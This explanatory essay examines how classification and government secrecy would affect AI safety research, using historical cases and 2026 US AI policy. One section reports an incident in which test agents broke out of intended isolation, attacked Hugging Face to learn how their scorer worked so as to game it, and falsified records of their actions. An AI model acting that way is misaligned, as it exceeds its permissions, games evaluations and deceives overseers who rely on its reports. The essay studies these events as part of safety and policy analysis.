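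Today's secrecy orders tend to last. In fiscal 2018 agencies obtained 85 new orders and lifted 77, so the total hardly changed. From 2020 to 2024 they obtained 674 and lifted 81, according to figures from the Federation of American Scientists. The Navy asked for 168 of the 356 new orders in 2024 and the Air Force for 113. Only 94 were the type used for classified inventions, while 145 were the type used for export-controlled technology. The best available figures for fiscal 2025 come from *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion among patent specialists, which put the total at 6,543 and the orders on private inventors (John Doe orders) at 18. If that is right, John Doe orders have returned after a year without any.

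### Reforms and backlogs

Reformers have tried limiting who can create secrets. The number of officials with original classification authority fell from 2,215 in 2016 to 1,867 in 2017 and 1,661 in 2024. But in 2017, when the number of officials fell by 16 per cent, original classification decisions rose by 49 per cent. Many officials who still had the authority were not using it. At one agency, inspectors found four who had made no decision in nearly 15 years. Taking authority away from officials who don't use it does not reduce secrecy.

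Rewriting the classification guides probably does more, because staff copy from them millions of times a year. In 2017, 21 agencies completed a review of 2,865 guides, cancelling 221 and consolidating 533. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, merged all of its guides into one. Its entries explain why information needs protection, what damage disclosure could do and how to write about the subject without classified details. Similar entries would show researchers at a government AI laboratory which parts of a result they could discuss. But the quality of guides remains uneven. In 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce and State Departments and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found deficiencies in eight.

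Most classified records of historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption. In 2017 reviewers examined 83 million pages under this rule and released 55 per cent. They released 35 per cent of nearly 700,000 pages that had already been exempted once and were now about 50 years old. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) thought reviewers were correctly following guidance that was too cautious. Many also used pass-fail review, in which one sensitive sentence keeps a whole document secret. When members of the public asked for particular documents and reviewers could black out passages, agencies refused only 9 per cent of requests outright.

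But that route is slow. In 2017 agencies received 6,540 requests and closed 4,581, and 20,556 had been waiting for more than a year. The appeals panel had a backlog of 1,217 cases at the end of fiscal 2018 and still had about 1,200 in 2024. That year it decided 14 cases, closed 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones, a net reduction of 24. At that pace it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. A safety researcher who wanted the government to release an AI evaluation could not expect much help from this route.

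Software may be the most promising reform. The State Department began using AI in 2022 to help review old diplomatic cables, and by June 2024 the system had processed 450,000 of them. The CIA showed the Declassification Board its own tools in July 2025. Such tools could make review much cheaper, but if they are trained on past decisions, they will reproduce the caution in those decisions. An agency would therefore have to change its guidance as well as apply it faster.

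Political efforts have achieved less. Senators Ron Wyden and Jerry Moran announced plans for a declassification bill in 2019. In June 2022 National Security Council staff started a process to overhaul the rules. ISOO reported that by the end of 2024 the process had identified important improvements but produced no new published policy. A defence law for fiscal 2024 allowed the Declassification Board to hire up to 12 staff if money was available. In May 2026 the Board was still asking for stable funding.

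The Board's priority is to get the government to release a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports on al-Qaeda from the three years before September 11, along with 17 interview transcripts. The 9/11 Commission compiled these records and wanted them to become public, but they were still classified when the Board reported in May 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks.

### What the figures leave out

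ISOO's cost categories cover guards, computers, training and background checks, but not the harm that results when secrecy keeps people from knowing something. Lyman Briggs may have delayed the American programme by nine months when he left the British report on the atomic bomb in his safe, but these categories would have counted only the safe. The figures also exclude the harm from mistakes that officials use classification to hide.

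Discoveries that secrecy prevents are even harder to count. Gross could follow citations to inventions that eventually became public, but he could not observe an engineer who would have combined a secret radar circuit with his own idea in 1942, or a company that never entered a field because it couldn't see others' work. The loss could be larger in AI, because researchers in many places build on one another's methods within months, or smaller, because rivals often find the same method independently.

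The figures also omit the benefits of secrecy. If a foreign programme takes longer because its scientists lack a key fact, there is little evidence of what they would have done with it. It would therefore be wrong to compare the $18 billion cost with a benefit of zero, or to assume that every secret prevents a disaster.

Agencies could record the damage officials predict when they classify information, then compare those predictions with what happens after some of that information leaks or is released. ISOO's reports for 2017 and 2024 contain no such comparison.

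## How would classification affect AI safety research?

AI companies already keep much of their work private, so the harm from classification would come from losing research they still share. AI safety research (work on finding, explaining and preventing dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI systems) depends heavily on this shared research because many safety researchers work outside the companies that build the models.

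### What companies already withhold

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that drop may reflect new questions and newly included companies.

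Companies still publish a good deal about safety. They describe tests for dangerous capabilities in documents called system cards, release papers on how models work internally, and report some of their own failures. Outsiders can test commercial models by using them and can examine the internals of open-weight models, but they rarely get access to a company's unreleased models, its training records, or the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

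A company can, however, relax its own secrecy within days if it decides it needs help, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside groups examine the incident: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work at its offices that evening. Over six days there, they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.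 They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It chose the dates under investigation, and the agreed questions did not cover whether its safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100.

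The published findings were still detailed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the program that would score them worked, so that they could trick it. They expected the program to check records of their actions, so they experimented with falsifying those records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsifications.

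OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also found evidence that its training may have contributed. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized OpenAI's account for including almost none of the models' own words, unlike METR's. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

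Suppose a law or government contract had classified information about how well frontier models can attack computers. This is realistic, since the June 2026 order already requires a classified process for measuring that ability.

| What happened in 2026 | What would probably happen under the rule |
|---|---|
| The investigators started on the day they reached an agreement | Anyone without a clearance would have to wait for one, probably for months |
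| They read the agents' full reasoning | Cleared investigators could read the same material, and perhaps more of it |
| They published the number of agents, their motives and short quotations | An official would decide which of these to release |
| They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the text | They would need permission to describe what the government had removed |
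| Anyone could compare their account with OpenAI's | Only cleared people could compare the full accounts |

The rule would therefore do little harm to the investigation itself, as long as the government had enough cleared experts. It would mainly affect who could take part and what everyone else learned.

### A government that tests and publishes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, often before release. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried. This took an expert about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute published the times but not the methods. It has also reported that agents misbehaved during its own cyber tests, and Wijk and colleagues cite this as evidence that other companies'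 agents had improvised message boards too.

A strict classification rule could have blocked publication of even the seven-hour figure, since attackers can use it to estimate how much work they face. But the figure also showed other companies that better safeguards were possible, and customers that none was yet reliable. The methods would have been far more useful to an attacker than the times.

Governments can classify such results without a new law because their own staff produce them. The institute and its American counterpart published joint tests in 2024, but the American body has since stopped publishing its research.

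### Fewer people to find errors

Suppose a safety test contains a serious mistake, and each person who reads about the test has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the mistake. If 200 researchers read about it, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If only 20 people with security clearances read about it, the chance falls to about 33 per cent.

Better access could make up for much of this. If seeing the underlying data gave each of the 20 cleared readers a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88 per cent. But this calculation assumes that they judge independently, and colleagues at one agency are likely to miss some of the same things.

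The Hugging Face investigation shows how much access to data can matter. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, one of which overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart. They expect other errors remain, and readers without the transcripts can catch only some of them. Twenty people with access to the data might well do this kind of work better than a thousand who lack it.

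But outsiders with poor data can sometimes still find what insiders leave out, as they did after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986.

### Warnings that don't reach the people who need them

Operators at Chernobyl could shut down a reactor in an emergency by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorber, and when the rod was fully raised, there was a column of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the emergency system could briefly speed up the reaction there.

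Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* confirms that Soviet specialists measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the reactor that later exploded. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by an international expert group, the chief designer told other plants with reactors of this type and promised to correct the problem, but did not. The plants did not adopt the operating limits he recommended. Many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Officials had therefore circulated a warning about a flaw that people often describe as a secret kept from the operators.

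In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as Chernobyl's, damaged part of the fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A commission recognized the following year that the reactor's design was at fault, but the people in charge of running these plants did not learn the real causes. The Chernobyl staff therefore lacked a warning that might have made them more cautious about running the reactor with nearly all its control rods raised.

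In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl disaster by breaking rules. They did not mention the flaw in the control rods. When foreign analysts tried to reproduce the surge in power, some found that the published causes were too weak to explain it and publicly suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Scientists abroad, working with incomplete information, had helped expose a danger that Soviet designers had known about for more than three years.

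The expert group blamed poor communication, weak regulators and a lack of attention to safety, rather than formal classification. Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence about secrecy rules, and better evidence of what can happen when the people who run a dangerous machine do not learn why a similar one failed.

AI developers often train and test agents in similar ways, so the Hugging Face report gave them several things to check. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended route, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated were communicating through a shared software store. Another company can remove impossible tasks and inspect its own shared systems without knowing how the agents broke into Hugging Face.

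An agency could send the same advice to cleared staff at American companies. It would have more trouble reaching a start-up with no cleared staff, a university running its own agents, or a developer in China whose agents might attack an American target.

### Who may do the work

US agencies normally give security clearances only to American citizens, so a classified safety programme would exclude many researchers regardless of skill. The June 2026 export letter to Anthropic had a similar effect without classifying anything, because it covered the company's foreign employees, including any who worked on safety.

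Foreign testing bodies would depend on agreements between governments for access to American models. The UK institute would probably keep some access, because Britain and the United States already exchange secret information. But American officials could then gain a say in what it published about those models.

### Results that concern both safety and capability

The imaginary interpretability paper discussed earlier, which concerned both deception and cheaper training, has real counterparts. In 2022 OpenAI researchers described using people's ratings of answers to train a model to follow instructions. Safety researchers had helped develop this method to make AI systems do what people want. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A rule that classified large gains in efficiency might have hidden one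 of the most widely used safety methods.

The Hugging Face findings are also dual-use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together passed milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This means that safety researchers who test a single agent may underestimate what many can do together. A company or a foreign military could take the same finding as a reason to build larger teams of agents.

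An official who must choose a single marking for such a paper would probably choose the stricter one, for the reasons described in the previous section. The official could release a version without the capability results, but other researchers might not be able to tell whether the safety conclusion was right.

### Sandia's engineers and the bombs at Goldsboro

The history of American nuclear weapons shows that safety research can work well in secret and that officials can easily ignore it. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* states that the Air Force reported at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

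Engineers at Sandia, a government laboratory that did much of the weapons' engineering, gave a different account in secret. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell (National Security Archive, 2022). A switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. On the other bomb, the crash turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

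For half a century, the approved public account of a nuclear bomb accident in North Carolina was more reassuring than what the government's own experts believed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. He also concluded that this type of bomb wasn't safe enough to fly on bombers kept constantly in the air, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported that the public first read the memo 44 years after Jones wrote it, when a journalist obtained it.

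Sandia understood the problem despite secrecy. Between 1968 and 1972, its engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed, and worked out designs that would stay safe in a fire or crash. New bombs with these features entered service from 1976, but older ones were much harder to change. In 1974, a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification. Officials mostly delayed. Sandia's engineers then took a display of charred components to briefings. One senior official, Donald Cotter, reportedly asked the engineers, "Who do you guys think you are?" By 1990, more than 5,000 people outside the laboratory had attended a briefing, according to *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*.

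In September 1980 a B-52 carrying 12 nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The argument continued even after this. Bob Peurifoy, who led the engineers' campaign, briefed Senator John Glenn when he visited the laboratory in spring 1989, and Glenn took the matter to the Secretary of Energy. In spring 1990 the *Washington Post* published articles on the danger, with Peurifoy as a main source. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney temporarily removed the missile that most worried the engineers from bombers on alert, and he made the ban permanent in December.

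Officials had thus delayed for about 15 years, then acted little more than a year after an influential outsider got involved. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel of physicists similarly expressed concern that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended. NukeWatch (2019), a group critical of nuclear weapons, notes that removing the last of these weapons took two high-level scientific reviews and a journalist's exposé as well as the thousands of briefings.

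The delay had other causes besides secrecy. The armed services preferred to spend money on new weapons, and officials disliked admitting that old ones were unsafe. The Cold War was also ending by 1990, which made it easier to take missiles off bombers. But for most of those years, secrecy meant the engineers could appeal only to people with security clearances, many of whom had a stake in the existing weapons.

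Classification even restricted access to the lessons of this work. William Stevens, who had run Sandia's weapons safety department, later wrote a history of the work. He wanted as many government weapons specialists as possible to read it, but Sandia gave it a more restrictive marking than he had intended. He wrote a shorter version for wider distribution, but the Energy Department classified that too. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, requested the history in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, with parts still blacked out.

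AI researchers in a classified programme could face the same problem. They might correctly identify a model as dangerous and brief everyone with the right clearance, yet be unable to change a decision if the agency already depended on the model.

### What cleared researchers could do better

The Sandia engineers' record also supports the case for classified research. They could study real weapons and accident reports, which no university could have done, and their designs made later weapons much safer. The 1990 panel praised the government because no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since 1968. Stevens himself thought some safety information spread too widely. He worried that the detailed manuals given to military staff could help someone misuse a weapon, and recommended restricting them.

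Some AI tests also need secret knowledge, because companies whose staff lack security clearances can't always recognize a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. Government experts supplied a list of warning signs that the company's engineers could use. In preliminary tests the filter classified 96 per cent of conversations correctly. Anthropic was able to announce the result and offer to share its approach with other companies while the experts kept the underlying secrets.

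Rival companies might also share more if the government held the information. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards in training since May 2026, two months before the attack, and other companies' agents had done something similar. If every company had reported this behaviour in confidence to one agency, the agency's staff might have seen a pattern before the attack. Companies would be more willing to report if the agency could keep their methods from competitors, but less willing if it could also use the reports to restrict their products.

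A government investigator with a legal right of entry would not need a company's invitation and could ask questions that the company prefers to exclude. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's staff had to leave these questions aside at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues admit they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

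But investigators can have legal access to evidence without keeping their findings secret. Air-crash investigators can demand evidence from an airline and still publish what caused a crash. The argument for classifying part of an AI investigation is strongest for working attack methods and unrepaired weaknesses, which a criminal could use immediately. It is much weaker for the causes of an incident, the number of agents involved or the questions that investigators were not allowed to ask.

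### What would settle the disagreement

Much of this dispute depends on facts that nobody has yet collected. An agency could give a cleared team the full results of a safety test and outside researchers a version without attack methods, then count the serious errors each group found. If the cleared team found nearly all the errors that either group found, losing outside researchers would matter less than critics fear.

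Developers could also record how quickly other developers fix a problem after a public report and after a confidential warning. These records would have to include small and foreign developers, because confidential warnings might work well among five large American companies and badly for everyone else.

The case for classification would be stronger if investigators traced real attacks to details in published safety tests, or if companies gave a government custodian records they had refused to share with anyone else. It would be weaker if testers with security clearances repeatedly reported the same hazard and their agencies acted only after someone told Congress or the press.

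## What could the public, Congress and the courts still check?

The US government now reviews some AI models for dangerous abilities before their release, under rules it has not published. Only part of this arrangement is classified. The rest is undisclosed, but outsiders have some ways to learn about it that they would lose if the government classified everything.

### What the June order set up

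In Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, the White House directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process that measures how well AI models can attack computers and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

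The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then give officials access to it for up to 30 days. This access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not necessarily before the model reaches the public. The government helps the developer choose these partners, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have the model to themselves. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the shorter period was a compromise between officials who worried about security and those who opposed regulation.

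### Unclassified but unpublished

The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which many people outside the government expected to read. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three people told Axios that only participating companies will get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

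Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who described that meeting to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relays several points:

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly.
- It leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the review, models stay in high-security storage, few employees can use them, and detailed logs show who did.
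- Officials from several offices take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

The exemption for open models is a major policy choice, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. One reason for the exemption is that a review could burden small developers and universities, but the White House made the choice without a public debate. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

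The government has also stopped publishing some test results. In June, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to halt its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. By November it had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Some people told AP that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

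### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the framework. The short deadline helps explain why the company switched both models off for everyone.

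The department relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model, and it gave no reasons in its letter. It lifted all the controls on June 30, the 19th day they were in force. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. That suggests the government had a specific weakness in mind, but outsiders cannot tell how serious it was or whether a less drastic order would have been enough.

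OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners on June 26, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The general release followed on July 9, after the administration approved it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a programme is voluntary only in name when companies have just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI had been discussing its plans with officials and might have agreed anyway, but a company that wanted to refuse would have known that the government could do the same to it.

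### What critics want, and the replies

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. She wants the government to explain what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will be told. If a review misses its deadline, she thinks the developer should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also asks for annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. About 100 organizations had early access when she wrote in August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

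Conner worries more about abuse. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he points out that under secret rules a president could give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, or hold back a model that competes with one in which his family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, but secrecy would prevent outsiders from ruling them out.

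The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies the narrower problem that no independent expert can catch mistakes, because the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The paper proposes that research centres such as MITRE, which work for the Defense Department and already have secure buildings, check the assessments. AI developers do not pay these centres, so the centres have no financial reason to please them. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, does pay the centres, so they might catch technical errors more readily than abuses of power.

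One reply to the critics is that tests lose value once people know their contents. Hickok (2026), one of those critics, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to fail them while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they don't apply to a deadline or an appeals procedure. It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of trusted partners, because doing so would expose favouritism but might also help hackers work out where to look for an unreleased model.

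Reed Albergotti of Semafor admits that secrecy does little for public confidence, but thinks the government doesn't have much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what is coming. That knowledge could help it attack and defend computers, so it would want to keep it private anyway.

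Albergotti may well be right that the tests are immature, but publishing the framework would do little harm if it contains little of value to an adversary. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes. Albergotti's point about cyberattacks is stronger, but it supports secrecy only for particular findings. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government networks. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency could have it repaired or keep it secret and use it for spying, and the public could not tell which it had done.

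### Congress

Congress has more leverage than any other outside body because the government needs it to renew a legal protection. The June order also created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Companies share more freely because a 2015 law protects them from being sued for doing so. That protection was due to expire on September 30. A senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to Protect Democracy. In August the Senate voted to extend the protection into December, while the House passed a funding bill with no extension. Legislators could make a longer renewal conditional on seeing the rules.

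Senators have already written to the administration about the framework, and in August Congress began asking why the testing centre had stopped publishing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy. The Congressional Research Service raised the separate concern that sensitive details about many models would be stored together in federal systems and attract hackers. Legislators can hardly judge that risk unless they know what officials collect and where they store it.

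Classifying the framework would not necessarily keep it from Congress. Members can receive secret information without the background checks required of others, usually through the intelligence and armed services committees. But many of their staff lack clearances, members of other committees may not get a briefing, and those who attend can't repeat the details to voters or consult outside experts. Members also need to know that a problem exists before they can ask for a briefing on it. Senator Glenn could act on Sandia's warnings about unsafe nuclear weapons because engineers briefed him.

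Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Committees can still ask the office to investigate, because its powers come from statute. Congress can also write reporting duties into law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a proposal De Mooy cites, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents.

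A bill introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would replace the voluntary system with mandatory NSA reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would last 30 days, could be extended by another 30, and would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, which would give companies a firmer timetable than they appear to have now. Gottheimer said outside testers could not replace the government, partly because they lack security clearances. Secrecy about the tests would then be a reason to exclude people who might check them independently.

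### The courts

A court can review a decision only if someone knows about it and has the right to challenge it. Anthropic knew about the June order, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers. It had won a preliminary injunction in an earlier dispute with the government, according to filings that Law360 lists. Judges will therefore sometimes act against the executive even when it invokes security. But the government lifted the controls before any court ruled, and a company that expects officials to review its next model has a reason not to sue.

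Customers and researchers are in a weaker position. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks the most important legal questions about AI now concern the First Amendment. Ball asks who outside the companies would have the right to bring such cases. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 could show harm, but a researcher who only suspects that secret rules kept her off the list of trusted partners would struggle to show even that.

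The Freedom of Information Act avoids this problem because anyone can request government records under it without proving harm. On August 7 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the participants and the legal authority behind the programme. When it got no substantive response, it sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the search. Its request did not cover the classified tests or threshold, and it did not sue the NSA, which can withhold most information about its activities under a 1959 law. Hickok wrote in June that nobody could use such requests to get the benchmarking criteria or the results. The framework itself is unclassified, but the agencies could still argue that parts of it contain companies' confidential business information or officials' internal advice.

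The lawsuit had not made the framework public by October 13, when Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Delay may matter as much as the verdict, because companies release new models every few weeks or months, and Protect Democracy argues that each release may bring new decisions under rules the public cannot see.

If the government classified the framework, it could invoke a separate exemption from disclosure. Judges can read classified records in private to decide whether the exemption applies, but they usually defer to officials' predictions of harm. The ACLU of Florida describes an earlier lawsuit over intelligence agencies' documents on AI. The agencies had not released any of them, even with passages blacked out.

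### The accident report in *Reynolds*

Judges' deference owes much to the Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds*. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would seriously harm national security. The trial judge offered to read the report privately, and when the Air Force refused that too, he ruled for the widows.

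The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1953. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but should not insist on seeing the document, even alone, if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The Court accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. It noted that the widows could question the surviving crew instead, as the Air Force had offered. The widows later settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

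In 2000 one engineer's daughter found the declassified report on the internet. It showed that the bomber had a history of engine trouble and lacked heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent fires, but it gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court, claiming that the Air Force had deceived the judges in 1953. They lost in 2005, when an appeals court held that the Air Force might honestly have feared that the report would reveal how the bomber worked. The case shows that the Supreme Court let the government withhold evidence of its own negligence without any judge having read it, though it doesn't prove that officials lied.

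The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the NSA finds that a model sometimes attacks systems it was not told to attack, but still lets the developer release it. The model then disables a hospital's computers, and patients' families sue the developer. They would want to use the NSA's assessment as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The government could claim the privilege even though the dispute is between private parties, and without the assessment the families might be unable to prove their case. Unlike the widows, they could have outside experts test the released model, but tests of its behavior would not show what the developer knew before the release.

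### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Agencies have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can read secret files and report to Congress, so classification hinders them less than it does outsiders. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency applies its threshold consistently or whether trusted partners have ties to officials. De Mooy suggests that the reviewing agency should have to notify an inspector general or Congress if it fails to publish required figures.

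Inspectors general have limited independence. The law lets senior officials stop some of their investigations in the intelligence agencies on security grounds, though the officials must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate them.

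Private auditors may provide another check. On December 3, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors' value to the public will depend on how much they disclose outside the companies.

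The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 provides the main lawful route for a government employee to report something wrong in a secret programme. It lets staff and contractors of intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. A credible complaint should then go to the agency's head and on to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld such a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Congress learned that it existed because the inspector general told the committees.

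An AI company's employee may not have even this route. An engineer who thinks the NSA has cleared a dangerous model does not work for the agency, and if her company volunteered the model, she does not work under an NSA contract either. California protects certain employees at frontier companies who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, but a state cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. The engineer could safely report what the company's own tests found, but it is much less clear whom she could tell about the results of the government's tests.

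### The press and the radiation experiments

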